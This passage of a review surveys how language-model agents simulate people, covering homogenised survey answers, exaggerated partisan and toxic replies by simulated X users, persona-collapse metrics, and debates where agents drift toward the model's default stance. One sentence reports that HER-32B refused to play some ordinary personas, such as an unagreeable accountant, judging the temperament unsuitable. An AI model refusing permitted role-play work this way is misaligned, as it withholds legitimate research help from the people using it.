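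| | Correct answers | Spread (people = 1) | Correlation between questions (people = 1) | Correlation of attitudes with ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic agents | 60.4% | 0.70 | 2.83 | 0.57 |
| Interview agents | 69.4% | 0.84 | 2.01 | 0.43 |
| Interview and survey agents | 72.8% | 0.87 | 1.74 | 0.38 |
| Conventional model | 72.6% | 0.85 | 1.45 | – |
| People | 79.5% (repeat answers) | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |

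Richer data reduced every distortion in the table, including the excessive link between ideology and attitudes, but eliminated none. The conventional model has no default stance and was not trained to please anyone, yet its answers vary about as little as those of the best-informed agents. Best guesses leave out whatever the guesser cannot predict, so they vary less than the people they describe. The language model also seems to add some excess correlation between questions, and a lot when it is given demographic personas.

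A more accurate model can produce a less varied population. Opus 5.5 was 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o with every kind of persona, but the spread of the interview agents' answers was 0.84 of the human figure, down from 0.93 with GPT-4o. The agents also exaggerated the experimental effects more, with a median effect 3.3 times the human one for GPT-4o and 5.2 times for Opus 5.5. Effect sizes are measured in standard deviations, so they grow when agents in the same condition give similar answers, and this accounted for about a third of the excess.

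### Simulated users of X

Agents in a simulated social network write their own posts instead of choosing from fixed answers, as they do in personality tests and surveys. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) selected 1,186 real users from a collection of 21 million interactions on X about the 2024 US presidential election. Six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families replied to the same tweets that these users had replied to. In one condition, the prompt contained only a score for the user's political leaning, from −1 (left) to +1 (right). In the other, it contained the username, biography and 30 of the user's tweets, but no score.

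A classifier then labelled each reply as pro-Democratic (−1), pro-Republican (+1) or neutral (0). Ideological consistency is

1 − average of |C − s| / 2,

where C is the user's leaning, rounded to −1, 0 or +1, and s is the label of a reply. For a Republican user, a pro-Republican reply thus scores 1, a neutral one ½ and a pro-Democratic one 0. Real partisans often write tweets that support nobody, so an agent that scores close to 1 is a caricature.

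DeepSeek's agents for Republican users wrote pro-Republican replies about 45% of the time when given only the score, and 95% of the time when given the tweets. For users classified as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The agents also overused each side's political symbols. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 up to 10 to 15 times as often.

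Agents given the user's tweets also wrote toxic replies more often than agents given only the user's political leaning, which rarely did. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, rated about 5% of the real replies as toxic, and Google's models exceeded that rate when given the tweets. Nudo and colleagues also ranked each reply by toxicity among the 30 tweets from the user in the prompt. A faithful imitator's replies would rank in the middle on average, but most models' replies tended to rank higher, and those from Google's models often matched or exceeded the most toxic tweet.

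This exaggeration came partly from the prompt, which again made one topic salient. All 30 tweets came from a collection about the election, so the user seemed to talk about nothing else, and the prompt told the model to reply "according to your profile". Nudo and colleagues accept that using a user's general tweets might have led to different results.

Nudo and colleagues report that the models caricatured both left-leaning and right-leaning users, but right-leaning users more. The difference was slight for partisan hashtags. Counts in the supplement suggest an opposite asymmetry. When the larger DeepSeek model received the tweets, its pro-Democratic replies rose from 580 to 2,468 out of about 3,890, while its pro-Republican replies fell from 1,197 to 1,130. Four of the other five models also wrote many more pro-Democratic replies. The users were the same in both conditions, so many agents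 simulating neutral users probably took the Democratic side. That would fit the left-leaning default stance, but the classifier may also have missed some users' real leanings, because it counted a tweet as neutral unless it openly supported a side.

### Measuring persona collapse

The comparisons so far have each used one question or one trait. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine the distribution of a whole simulated population. "Persona collapse" is their term for a form of homogenisation in which a model is given many different personas but the differences between them disappear from its answers.

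Xiao and colleagues' 1,144 personas combined 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, political ideology, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each of the "Big Five" personality traits. Eight instruction-tuned models played all of them. The human reference for the 44-item personality test was 2,058 people from *Twin-2K-500*. Each person's 44 answers are the coordinates of a point, so a population forms a cloud in 44 dimensions. Xiao and colleagues describe this cloud with three measures.

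Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby. Around each real person j, draw a sphere that just reaches the k-th nearest other real person. Then

coverage = (1/N) · Σ cⱼ,

where N is the number of real people and cⱼ is 1 if at least one simulated person lies inside the sphere and 0 if none does.

Uniformity describes whether the simulated people are scattered or clumped. Choose some random points in the region they occupy and let u be the distance from each to the nearest simulated person. Then choose equally many simulated people and let w be the distance from each to the nearest other one. The measure is

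H = Σu / (Σu + Σw).

For a random scatter, the two sums are about equal and H is near 0.5. When the points form tight clumps, neighbours are close and most random points fall in empty space, so H approaches 1. For an even grid, H moves towards 0.

Complexity estimates in how many independent directions people differ from those most like them. If r₁, …, rₖ are the distances from one person to the k nearest others, in increasing order, the estimate for that person is

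D = −[ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(rₗ / rₖ) ]⁻¹,

with l running from 1 to k − 1. Along a line, neighbours lie at steadily growing distances, and D is close to 1. In a space of many dimensions most of the neighbours lie at nearly the same distance, so the logarithms are close to 0 and D is large.

The last two columns of the table compare the personas' assigned traits with their test scores. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the assigned level of a trait and the test score. The gap is Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of the "high" and "low" personas divided by the standard deviation within those groups.

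| | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity | Fidelity | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
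| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model's simulated population resembles the human one on all three measures. MiniMax-M2-Her has the most complex population, but almost all of it lies outside the region where people are. Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, but adding personas did not fix the collapse. As the number grew, the models gained little coverage or complexity and moved further from an H of 0.5.

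Most of the complexity values are near five, probably because the test measures five traits and each persona specifies a level for all five. A model that derives all 44 answers from those five levels will produce a roughly five-dimensional cloud, which will be clumpy if each trait has only a few distinct levels. Real people also answer individual items for their own reasons or carelessly. Both raise the human figure, and the measure does not separate them.

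The personas also do not match the reference people, who are all American, so low coverage could partly reflect the random mix of attributes. That mix does not fully explain the result for Qwen3-32B, at least, because its answers still split into separate clusters on a two-dimensional map when Xiao and colleagues gave it the profiles of the same 2,058 people.

### Faithful personas, exaggerated differences

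Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap above 6. Xiao and colleagues call this a trade-off between fidelity and diversity. A model can most reliably keep every "high" persona above every "low" one by placing the two groups at opposite ends of the scale, where they no longer overlap.

The paper compares the gaps with typical differences between human groups, which are 0.1 to 0.5, and with the convention that a d of 2 is "huge". But those groups, such as men and women, are not defined by the trait being measured. A fairer comparison would sort real people into thirds by one extraversion test and compare the top and bottom thirds on a second. If scores follow a bell curve and the two tests correlate at 0.9, d is about 3. The faithful models' gaps are two to more than four times as large, so the models do exaggerate, but less than the paper's comparison suggests.

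Training models to play characters did not improve coverage. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on literary characters, had coverage of 0.16, down from 0.47, and 83.7% of its answers on the personality test were the neutral "3". Similar training lowered Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, which had reinforcement learning as well, had higher complexity but coverage of only 0.38. It also refused some personas, including an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, on the grounds that this temperament was unsuited to a stable accounting career.

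The comparison covers only two training pipelines and eight models, none of them a leading commercial one. It also cannot show the effect of the original instruction tuning, because every model had already been through it. Still, training a model to stay in character may not make a population of such characters more varied.

### Where political ideology explains almost nothing

The same personas also judged 131 moral dilemmas, and their political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers. That figure may overstate the effect of ideology, because with 1,144 personas in four political categories, ideology would explain about 0.26% of the variance (3/1,143) by chance even if it had no effect. In survey simulations, by contrast, party explains several times as much of the variance as it does among real people.

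The questions are probably a large part of the reason. Survey questions cover topics such as taxes or climate policy, on which the parties have known positions. In each dilemma, somebody describes a conflict, and the persona decides whether the narrator or the others are in the wrong. The parties have no positions on a quarrel between flatmates, for example. The model was also told to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer", which is nearly an instruction to ignore the persona's politics.

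The personas differ as well. One set had 26 attributes, including ideology under labels such as "left communitarian", while the survey personas had about six, including a familiar party name. The choice of persona matters even when the questions stay the same, as the correlation between ideology and attitudes in the GSS agents fell from 0.57 with demographic personas to 0.38 with full interviews and surveys. Among real respondents, party also correlates with religion, region and race, so its apparent influence includes some of theirs. This does not happen when personas combine attributes more or less at random.

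Finally, the survey results are expressed as ratios to human data, but nobody gave the 131 dilemmas to real people. Ideology may explain just as little of people's judgements, in which case the models' results would be accurate in this respect. To separate these causes, a researcher could give the same personas both the dilemmas and partisan survey questions, with and without the instruction to be impartial, and collect human answers to both. Until then, an agent's impartial judgement of a family quarrel is not evidence that it will be moderate in a debate about immigration.

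## Debates between two or three agents

In a debate, unlike in a questionnaire, agents respond to each other. If their opinions then converge, the cause may be persuasion or drift towards the model's default stance.

### Drift towards the default agent

Taubenfeld and colleagues ran the original experiment in 2024 with 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents. The debates covered gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, topics on which a 2023 Pew survey had found the parties especially far apart. A typical debate was between a Republican, a Democrat and a "default" agent, which was told only "You are an American". The researchers ran each set-up 40 times with different agents, and the published curves show the agents' average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the results come from GPT-3.5, but two small open models, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, behaved similarly.

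The default agent's rating hardly moved during the debates. On guns, racism and climate change it was on the Democratic side, and the Republicans' ratings moved a long way towards it. On illegal immigration it favoured neither side, and both parties moved towards the middle. Most of the change came in the first round of replies, and the ratings changed little after the third. The partisans' average ratings approached the default agent's but never crossed it.

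These three-way debates alone are weak evidence of a pull towards the default. When the default agent leans Democratic, the Republican is outnumbered two to one, so ordinary compromise would also move the average to the left. But the partisans drifted in the same direction when the default agent was absent. If a Republican at 3 and a Democrat at 9 moved equally far towards each other, their average would stay at 6. If they ended at 7 and 8 instead, their average would rise to 7.5, which equal compromise cannot explain.

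Unequal persuasion could still explain this, for example if the Democrats had better arguments. The debates between two Republicans are more informative because no agent argues the Democratic case. The Republican agents in these debates also became more moderate and moved towards the model's default, whether or not a default agent took part. Pairs of Democrats moved towards the default too.

### Retraining the model and keeping the personas

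If the default stance causes the drift, changing that stance should change the views the agents end up with, even when their personas stay the same. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Mistral 7B (training it further) on answers from an agent playing a Republican. They wrote 10 neutral questions about politics, had the model add 90 similar ones, and collected 20 answers to each from the agent. Training on these 2,000 answers took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

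The basic training method was next-token prediction, as in pretraining. A setting called the rank controls how many numbers the training can adjust, so a higher rank allows a larger change. The researchers also tried adding a stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the Republican's answer over a Democrat's. The table shows the default agent's final rating in the debate on racism, where a high rating means the agent considers racism a serious problem. It also gives the percentage of correct answers on two tests of general ability: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

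| Training | Racism rating | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 59.0 | 83.6 |
| Next-token, rank 16 | 5.1 | 57.6 | 81.8 |
| Next-token, rank 64 | 4.3 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Next-token, rank 128 | 2.5 | 54.3 | 79.7 |
| Next-token, rank 256 | 1.9 | 48.6 | 73.8 |
| With DPO, rank 8 | 0.4 | 57.0 | 81.4 |

Next-token training lowered the rating to 1.9, but the model's MMLU score dropped by 10.4 points. With DPO, the rating fell further, to 0.4, and the MMLU score dropped by only 2 points.

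These ratings come from the default agent, so they show only that the training changed the default stance. The causal evidence comes from the partisan agents, which kept their original background stories. After training on a Republican's answers, all three agents' ratings fell on climate change and rose on illegal immigration, both shifts toward the Republican position. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect.

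This is good evidence that the model's own leaning affects what its agents say, whatever their personas. It is less conclusive about the drift, because every training example was a Republican's answer to a political question. The training may therefore also have made the model worse at playing Democrats from the first reply. To isolate the drift, a researcher would have to separate an agent's starting opinion from the opinion it moves towards.

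### An equation for one round

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) uses an equation to make that separation. In the experiment, since extended to newer models, two agents exchange three-sentence messages for five rounds about one of twelve statements. The statements range from "Climate change is an important issue to address" to "Pizza is better than sushi". Each agent starts with an assigned opinion between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree), given as a monologue written by another copy of the model. After every round, the program prompts each agent for its current opinion, outside the conversation.

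Let xᵢ be the opinion of agent i and xⱼ that of its partner. The expected change in one round is

Δxᵢ = α(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β(b − xᵢ) + γ(2 − xᵢ) + δ(s − xᵢ).

- The interaction term, with strength α, moves the agent towards its partner. It has the same form as the rule in older opinion models.
- The topic bias, with strength β, moves the agent towards an attractor b, which differs from topic to topic and which the researchers estimate from the data.
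- The agreement bias, with strength γ, moves the answer towards "strongly agree", whatever the statement.
- The anchoring bias, with strength δ, applies only to the agent that speaks second. It moves that agent towards s, the opinion with which the first speaker began.

Each strength also shrinks exponentially at its own rate as the discussion goes on, so early rounds have the most effect. Random noise accounts for the rest of the movement.

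To distinguish topic bias from agreement bias, Brockers and colleagues also used a negated form of each statement. A model with a topic bias on free will should reverse its answer when the statement becomes "Humans do not possess free will", so b changes sign in the equation, while the 2 in the agreement term does not. Mixtral, one of the models they tested, showed clear agreement bias when it had no role, with an average answer of +1 to both versions.

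### Agreement without persuasion

A simplified round shows why the terms need separating. Suppose Carl starts at −2 on the climate statement and his opponent Dana at +1. The interaction strength is 0.2, the topic bias is 0.3 and the attractor is +1.5. The example omits the decay, the noise and the other two biases. These strengths are invented for easy arithmetic and are much larger than the fitted ones.

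| | Carl | Dana | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | −2.00 | +1.00 | −0.50 | 3.00 |
| Change from interaction | +0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | |
| Change from topic bias | +1.05 | +0.15 | +0.60 | |
| After the round | −0.35 | +0.55 | +0.10 | 0.90 |

Carl appears to have given up most of his opposition after hearing Dana, but nearly two thirds of his movement came from the topic bias. The interaction terms are equal and opposite, so they cancel out in the average m, which follows

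m ← m + 0.3(1.5 − m).

The average therefore moves 30% of the remaining distance to the attractor in each round, wherever the agents start. Over five rounds it rises from −0.5 to about 1.16. If both agents had started at +2, it would have fallen to about 1.58. With interaction alone, it would have stayed at −0.5.

The gap between the agents is a much poorer guide. In this example, each round leaves 1 − 2(0.2) − 0.3 = 0.3 of the gap. If we set the interaction to zero, each round still leaves only 0.7 of the gap, which shrinks from 3 to 0.5 after five rounds. The agents would appear to resolve five sixths of their disagreement, although neither had influenced the other.

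Agents can also change their answers without any conversation. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o agents reconsider exam questions on which they disagreed. When the agents received no information about one another, 37% of the answers changed. Experiments designed to test persuasion are needed to determine how much of the remaining agreement it explains.

### Six models compared

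Brockers and colleagues fitted their equation to six models, including DolphinMixtral, a version of Mixtral retrained to remove the effects of safety training. The table gives the strength of each term at the start of a discussion, averaged over the twelve topics.

| | Interaction | Topic bias | Agreement bias | Anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.022 | −0.036 |
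| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.037 | 0.063 | −0.015 | −0.035 |
| DolphinMixtral | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.010 | −0.002 |
| Mixtral | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.019 | −0.015 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.000 | −0.013 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.004 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −0.007 |

When the researchers fitted each term alone, topic bias explained more of the movement than any other term in all six models. The attractors lay near the expert consensus on questions such as climate change, and closer to zero on matters of taste. They also tended to match the answers the models gave with no assigned opinion, though far from exactly.

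In GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1, the two most capable models, interaction starts out about twice as strong as topic bias. Their interaction terms are still the weakest in the table, and interaction has a larger share of the movement in these models mainly because their biases are so small. Grok's interaction may be practically zero, and its agents stayed about as far apart as they began. In GPT-4o-mini, interaction fades roughly three times as fast as topic bias, which may be why topic bias still explains more of its movement over a whole discussion. The two models also differ from the other four in their developers and training, so capability may not explain these differences.

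The negative anchoring values probably reflect the second speaker's lack of response to its partner in the first round more than any active movement away from the first speaker's opening position. In that round, the opening position is also the first speaker's current opinion, so for the second speaker the anchoring and interaction terms have the same form and add up. For GPT-4o-mini the sum is 0.013 − 0.013 = 0, which means that on average the second speaker hardly responds to its partner in the first round. Anchoring alone predicted very little of the movement in any model.

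Some agents did not start the debate with their assigned opinion. Llama was once told to write a monologue strongly rejecting vaccination but wrote a defence of vaccines, and the resulting agent started at +1.99 rather than −2. Researchers therefore need to measure agents' opinions before the first message as well as after the last.

### Moving the attractor

Brockers and colleagues also fine-tuned Mixtral on text written by people. They selected 725 messages for each of the five opinion levels from about 30,000 Telegram messages on climate change, and trained one version of the model on each set. They then estimated a separate attractor for each starting opinion.

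With prompts alone, no model's agents had a negative attractor when their assigned opinion was "strongly disagree". They started as climate sceptics but moved towards the other side. After training on sceptical messages, these agents had a negative attractor, and across the five versions the attractor rose steadily with the opinion in the training text. This result supports the causal claim of Taubenfeld and colleagues more directly, because the equation separates the attractor from the starting opinion. Interaction also seemed to become stronger after training, but the evidence is only a trend, and the test covered a single topic.

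The equation gives both agents the same α, so it leaves out one possible cause of drift. If Carl yields more to Dana than she does to him, their average will move even without an attractor. Suppose there is no topic bias, and Carl's α is 0.3 while Dana's is 0.1. After one round they are at −1.1 and +0.7, and their average has risen from −0.5 to −0.2.

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 150,000 conversations in which simulated users tried to persuade a model with no political role. The four models (three Qwen and one Llama) accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is overreaching.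 Fine-tuning on different political material could largely remove or reverse the preference. This test used 52,304 articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI.

But unequal influence and a topic bias lead to different endpoints. With the unequal strengths above, Carl and Dana would settle at +0.25, and no strengths between 0 and ½ could take them beyond Dana's initial +1, whereas a topic bias can take both to +1.5. Unequal influence has no effect on two agents who already agree, so it cannot explain why pairs of Republicans became more moderate together.

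### Debates with different models and genders

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, repeated the three-way debate with a stricter format. A Republican, a Democrat and a Neutral agent (prompted with "You are Sam, an American") gave opening statements, debated for ten rounds and gave closing statements. They were given a concrete scenario and a question, such as whether gun ownership laws should be stricter, rather than the broad topic of gun violence. The five models were Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5.

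A separate model, Mistral 7B, scored every statement from 1 to 7, so the results do not depend on what the agents reported about themselves. Neutral agents again stood closer to the Democrats, and the Republicans generally moved towards them while the other two stayed roughly where they were. Agents therefore drift in what they say in the debate as well as in their private ratings. When the Republican spoke first, all agents were further right in the early rounds, but their final attitudes were much the same. An attractor would have this effect, since it gradually removes differences in where a debate starts.

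When the Neutral agent ran on the same model as one of the partisan agents, it did not side with that agent more often.

Announcing the end of the debate had a larger effect. When the prompt said that the closing statement was next, Republican agents shifted towards the Democrats in that statement on every topic except climate change, where they had already been moving that way. They did not shift without the announcement. Bandaru and colleagues suggest that pressure to commit brings out the model's underlying view. But the closing statement was also supposed to reflect any shift in opinion, which practically invites a concession.

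The researchers then added a gender to each persona, using only Llama 3.2. When the agents knew one another's gender, female Republicans took more conservative positions than male ones, by 0.32 points on the seven-point scale, but became more left-leaning when both opponents were men. Female Democrats also moved further left on most topics when both opponents were men. These effects are small, and each condition had only ten debates. Several of the reported p-values are between 0.02 and 0.04, and a few such results would be expected by chance given the many comparisons between topics and groups. It is therefore safer to conclude that a detail unrelated to the topic can change a debate than that models reproduce any particular relation between the sexes.

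### Echo chambers that fail to form

People who talk only to like-minded others often become more extreme. Taubenfeld and colleagues compare their debates between two agents of the same party with an experiment by Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in which Labour and Conservative supporters in England discussed government policy in groups. Groups with supporters of only one party became more polarised, whereas the agents became more moderate.

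The equation accounts for the agents' behaviour. If two Republicans both start at −2, the interaction term is zero because they agree, so only the topic bias moves them. With the invented strengths from Carl and Dana's debate, both move to −0.95 in one round. Two agents who both start at +1 move outwards to +1.15, which looks like an echo chamber although neither has influenced the other. An interaction term that only draws agents towards each other cannot make a group more extreme than its most extreme member, so the equation must leave out something that makes human groups more extreme.

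The contrast with people is harder to interpret because the prompt for the background stories asked for opposed positions, and an agent that starts near the end of the scale has little room to become more extreme. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, avoided this problem by adapting a classic experiment by Moscovici and Zavalloni, in which human groups moved further in the direction they had favoured before the discussion. Four agents started at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and talked until they agreed.

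The groups did not polarise, although their average rating started at +1.5 and had plenty of room to rise. In preliminary runs, the agreed position was 0.58 points closer to the centre than the initial average. In the 24 main runs, members' later ratings were 0.09 points lower on average, which could easily be due to chance, and 21 groups ended between 1 and 2. Telling the agents to speak their minds made them talk two and a half times as much but did not make them more extreme. The groups mostly compromised and showed little sign of being drawn strongly towards one position, so agents can fail to polarise even when their default stance is not moving them back towards it.

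Bandaru and colleagues reported echo chambers when a Neutral agent joined two agents from the same party. The partisan agents' attitudes became more intense, but only on certain topics: illegal immigration for Republicans, and guns and abortion for Democrats. Without the Neutral agent, attitudes rarely intensified, and when two Republicans debated alone, one of them usually dropped its persona and argued against the other. The word "debate" may prompt an agent to take the opposing side, although Taubenfeld and colleagues saw no significant difference when they called the exchange a conversation.

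A group with an outsider is hardly a typical echo chamber. The partisans' task in this debate format was to influence the Neutral agent, which gave them a reason to argue more forcefully, and a judge that scores speeches may treat forceful language as a sign of a stronger attitude. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* found the opposite effect in a 2026 simulation, where like-minded groups drifted away from neutral and a neutrally instructed model drew them back. Whether agents' attitudes become more extreme seems to depend on the task and the measurement at least as much as on who is in the group.

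### What is missing for newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the partisan debates of Taubenfeld and colleagues with the leading models of 2026. The nearest test with current models is *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), in which groups of two or three agents discussed 50 questions about political and social issues. The models were Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. Between 92.2% and 96.6% of final answers matched the initial ones.

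Qian's agents had no partisan personas and began from the models' own answers, so their stability may not mean that newer models no longer drift. The equation would predict the same stability for any agent that starts at its attractor. An agent with a Republican persona starts elsewhere and could behave quite differently.

Two other recent experiments partly fill the gap. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing personas and studied how they reached agreement in scenarios about topics such as impulsiveness and the pursuit of wealth. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) used partisan personas on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models, and compared their attitudes toward the opposing party before and after deliberation. Of the 415 GPT-5.1 personas in its analysis, 73.5% reversed on at least one question, so partisan personas can be unstable even on newer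 models.

Some evidence from larger groups also suggests that the answer depends on the model. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a shared attractor best described Gemini 3.7 Flash, while a rule that keeps agents partly tied to their initial opinions better fitted GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A researcher who plans a debate between Carl and Dana should therefore first run Carl against a second Republican on the same model. If both become more worried about the climate without anyone arguing for that view, Carl's later agreement with Dana will be weak evidence that she persuaded him.

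## Opinion change in networks of many agents

In a large population, most agents hear only some of the others, so the pattern of connections could affect how quickly opinions converge and where they end up. Two older models of opinion change in people predict both. Several studies from 2026 compare networks of language-model agents with those predictions.

### Repeated averaging

In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, including their own:

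xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

Here xⱼ(t) is person j's opinion after t rounds, and wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to it. No weight is negative, and the weights each person gives add up to 1. A weight of zero means i does not hear j, so the weights describe the network.

Suppose Carl rates the seriousness of climate change at 2 out of 10, while Dana and Ben both rate it at 8. Carl and Dana never meet, but both talk to Ben. Carl and Dana each give half the weight to their own rating and half to Ben's. Ben gives half to his own rating and a quarter to each of theirs.

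| Round | Carl | Ben | Dana | Gap between Carl and Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 6.50 | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 6.50 | 7.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 6.13 | 6.50 | 6.88 | 0.75 |
| Final | 6.50 | 6.50 | 6.50 | 0 |

They agree on 6.5, although their initial ratings average 6. The final opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones, and each person's weight, called centrality, depends on the network. Ben has a centrality of ½ because both of the others listen to him, and they have ¼ each. If Ben and Carl swapped places but everyone kept the same initial rating, they would agree on 5.

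The network also determines the speed. Disagreement eventually shrinks by a factor of |λ₂| per round, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, a number that is usually smaller when people are better connected. The time disagreement takes to halve is therefore

t½ = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|).

In the example λ₂ is ½, so the gap halves every round. With λ₂ at 0.9, halving would take 6.6 rounds.

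### Attachment to the first opinion

Real groups often stop short of agreement. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen allowed for this in 1990 by keeping each person partly attached to their first opinion:

xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − θᵢ) Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + θᵢ xᵢ(0).

The stubbornness θᵢ runs from 0 to 1, and if it is 0 for everyone, the model is the same as DeGroot's. If Carl, Ben and Dana all have a stubbornness of ½, they settle at 3.75, 7.25 and 7.75. Carl and Dana end up closer than they began but still 4 points apart. They settle quickly because each round moves the gap between them three quarters of the remaining way to its final value. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) sets out how opinions in a connected network of stubborn people settle at a fixed mixture of the initial ones.

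Both models only average opinions, so, as with pairs, no agent's opinion can leave the range of the initial opinions. If a group's opinions do leave that range, something other than averaging must have moved them, such as the topic bias that Brockers and colleagues measured.

### Ten agents and the facts

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) showed this kind of movement in an early experiment with larger groups. Ten GPT-3.5 agents had different personas and initial opinions spread evenly from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for). At each of 100 steps, the program picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet, and the other read it and reported its own view, which a separate model turned into a number.

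All 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy, had known answers. The agents discussed a "Theory XYZ" that was true in one version and false in the other. The table shows the average and standard deviation of the final opinions. In both confirmation-bias conditions, the agents also received an instruction to favour information that supported their beliefs.

| Added instruction | False theory: average | False theory: spread | True theory: average | True theory: spread |
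|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 | 0.60 | +0.52 | 0.66 |
| Weak confirmation bias | −0.96 | 0.87 | +0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong confirmation bias | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without the added instruction, the agents moved towards the scientific consensus, and they rejected falsehoods more firmly than they accepted truths. Even when all ten began by strongly agreeing (+2) that global warming was a hoax, they ended at −1.3. In DeGroot's model and in Friedkin and Johnsen's, ten people who all start at +2 stay there. Agents drifted in a similar way when they repeatedly reported their opinions without interacting, so much of the movement did not require a conversation.

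Agents instructed to show confirmation bias kept more of their disagreement, which Chuang and colleagues compare to the fragmentation in older simulations. However, the agents began with a spread of 1.49, so the strong instruction, to dismiss contrary information completely, mostly preserved differences the experimenters had created. The experiment also could not test the effect of network structure, because any agent could meet any other.

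### Speed from the network, destination from the topic

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) varied the network. Its 20 agents, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, discussed contested topics such as bitcoin, veganism and euthanasia for 80 rounds. The prompt told each agent how much weight to give its own previous view, typically 60 or 80%, and to divide the rest equally among its neighbours. Another model scored every message, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

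Across 110 experiments with different networks and weights, the time it took disagreement to halve closely followed the formula. But DeGroot's prediction of the final opinion was off by 0.32 on average. When Yazici and colleagues sorted opinions into "for", "neutral" and "against", the prediction was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while on veganism groups drifted towards approval.

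A small addition to DeGroot's model shows how it can predict the speed correctly and the destination wrongly. Let every agent also move a fraction β of the way to an attractor b in each round:

xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − β) Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + βb.

Disagreement is now multiplied by (1 − β)|λ₂| each round, while the group's centrality-weighted average covers a fraction β of its remaining distance to b. A weak bias can therefore have little effect on how fast the agents converge and still largely determine the opinion they reach. With λ₂ at 0.9 and β at only 0.02, the time for disagreement to halve falls from 6.6 rounds to 5.5, a difference that would be easy to miss, but over 80 rounds the average covers 80% of the distance to b.

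The match in speed partly reflects how well Gemini follows numerical instructions, because the prompt included the weights. When the researchers removed the self-weights, the final standard deviation doubled from 0.083 to 0.165.

### A term for the model's own view

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, estimated the strength of such a bias. In each simulation, 30 agents wrote posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control in response to posts from their neighbours. The random networks included some with hubs and some with separate communities. The researchers scored every post from −1 to +1 and fitted equations of the form

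xᵢ(t + 1) = s·xᵢ(t) + n·x̄ᵢ(t) + a·xᵢ(0) + β·b,

where x̄ᵢ is the average opinion of the agent's neighbours and the weights s, n, a and β add up to 1. In the version behind the table, like-minded neighbours could also count for more. The last column is calculated from the fitted weights.

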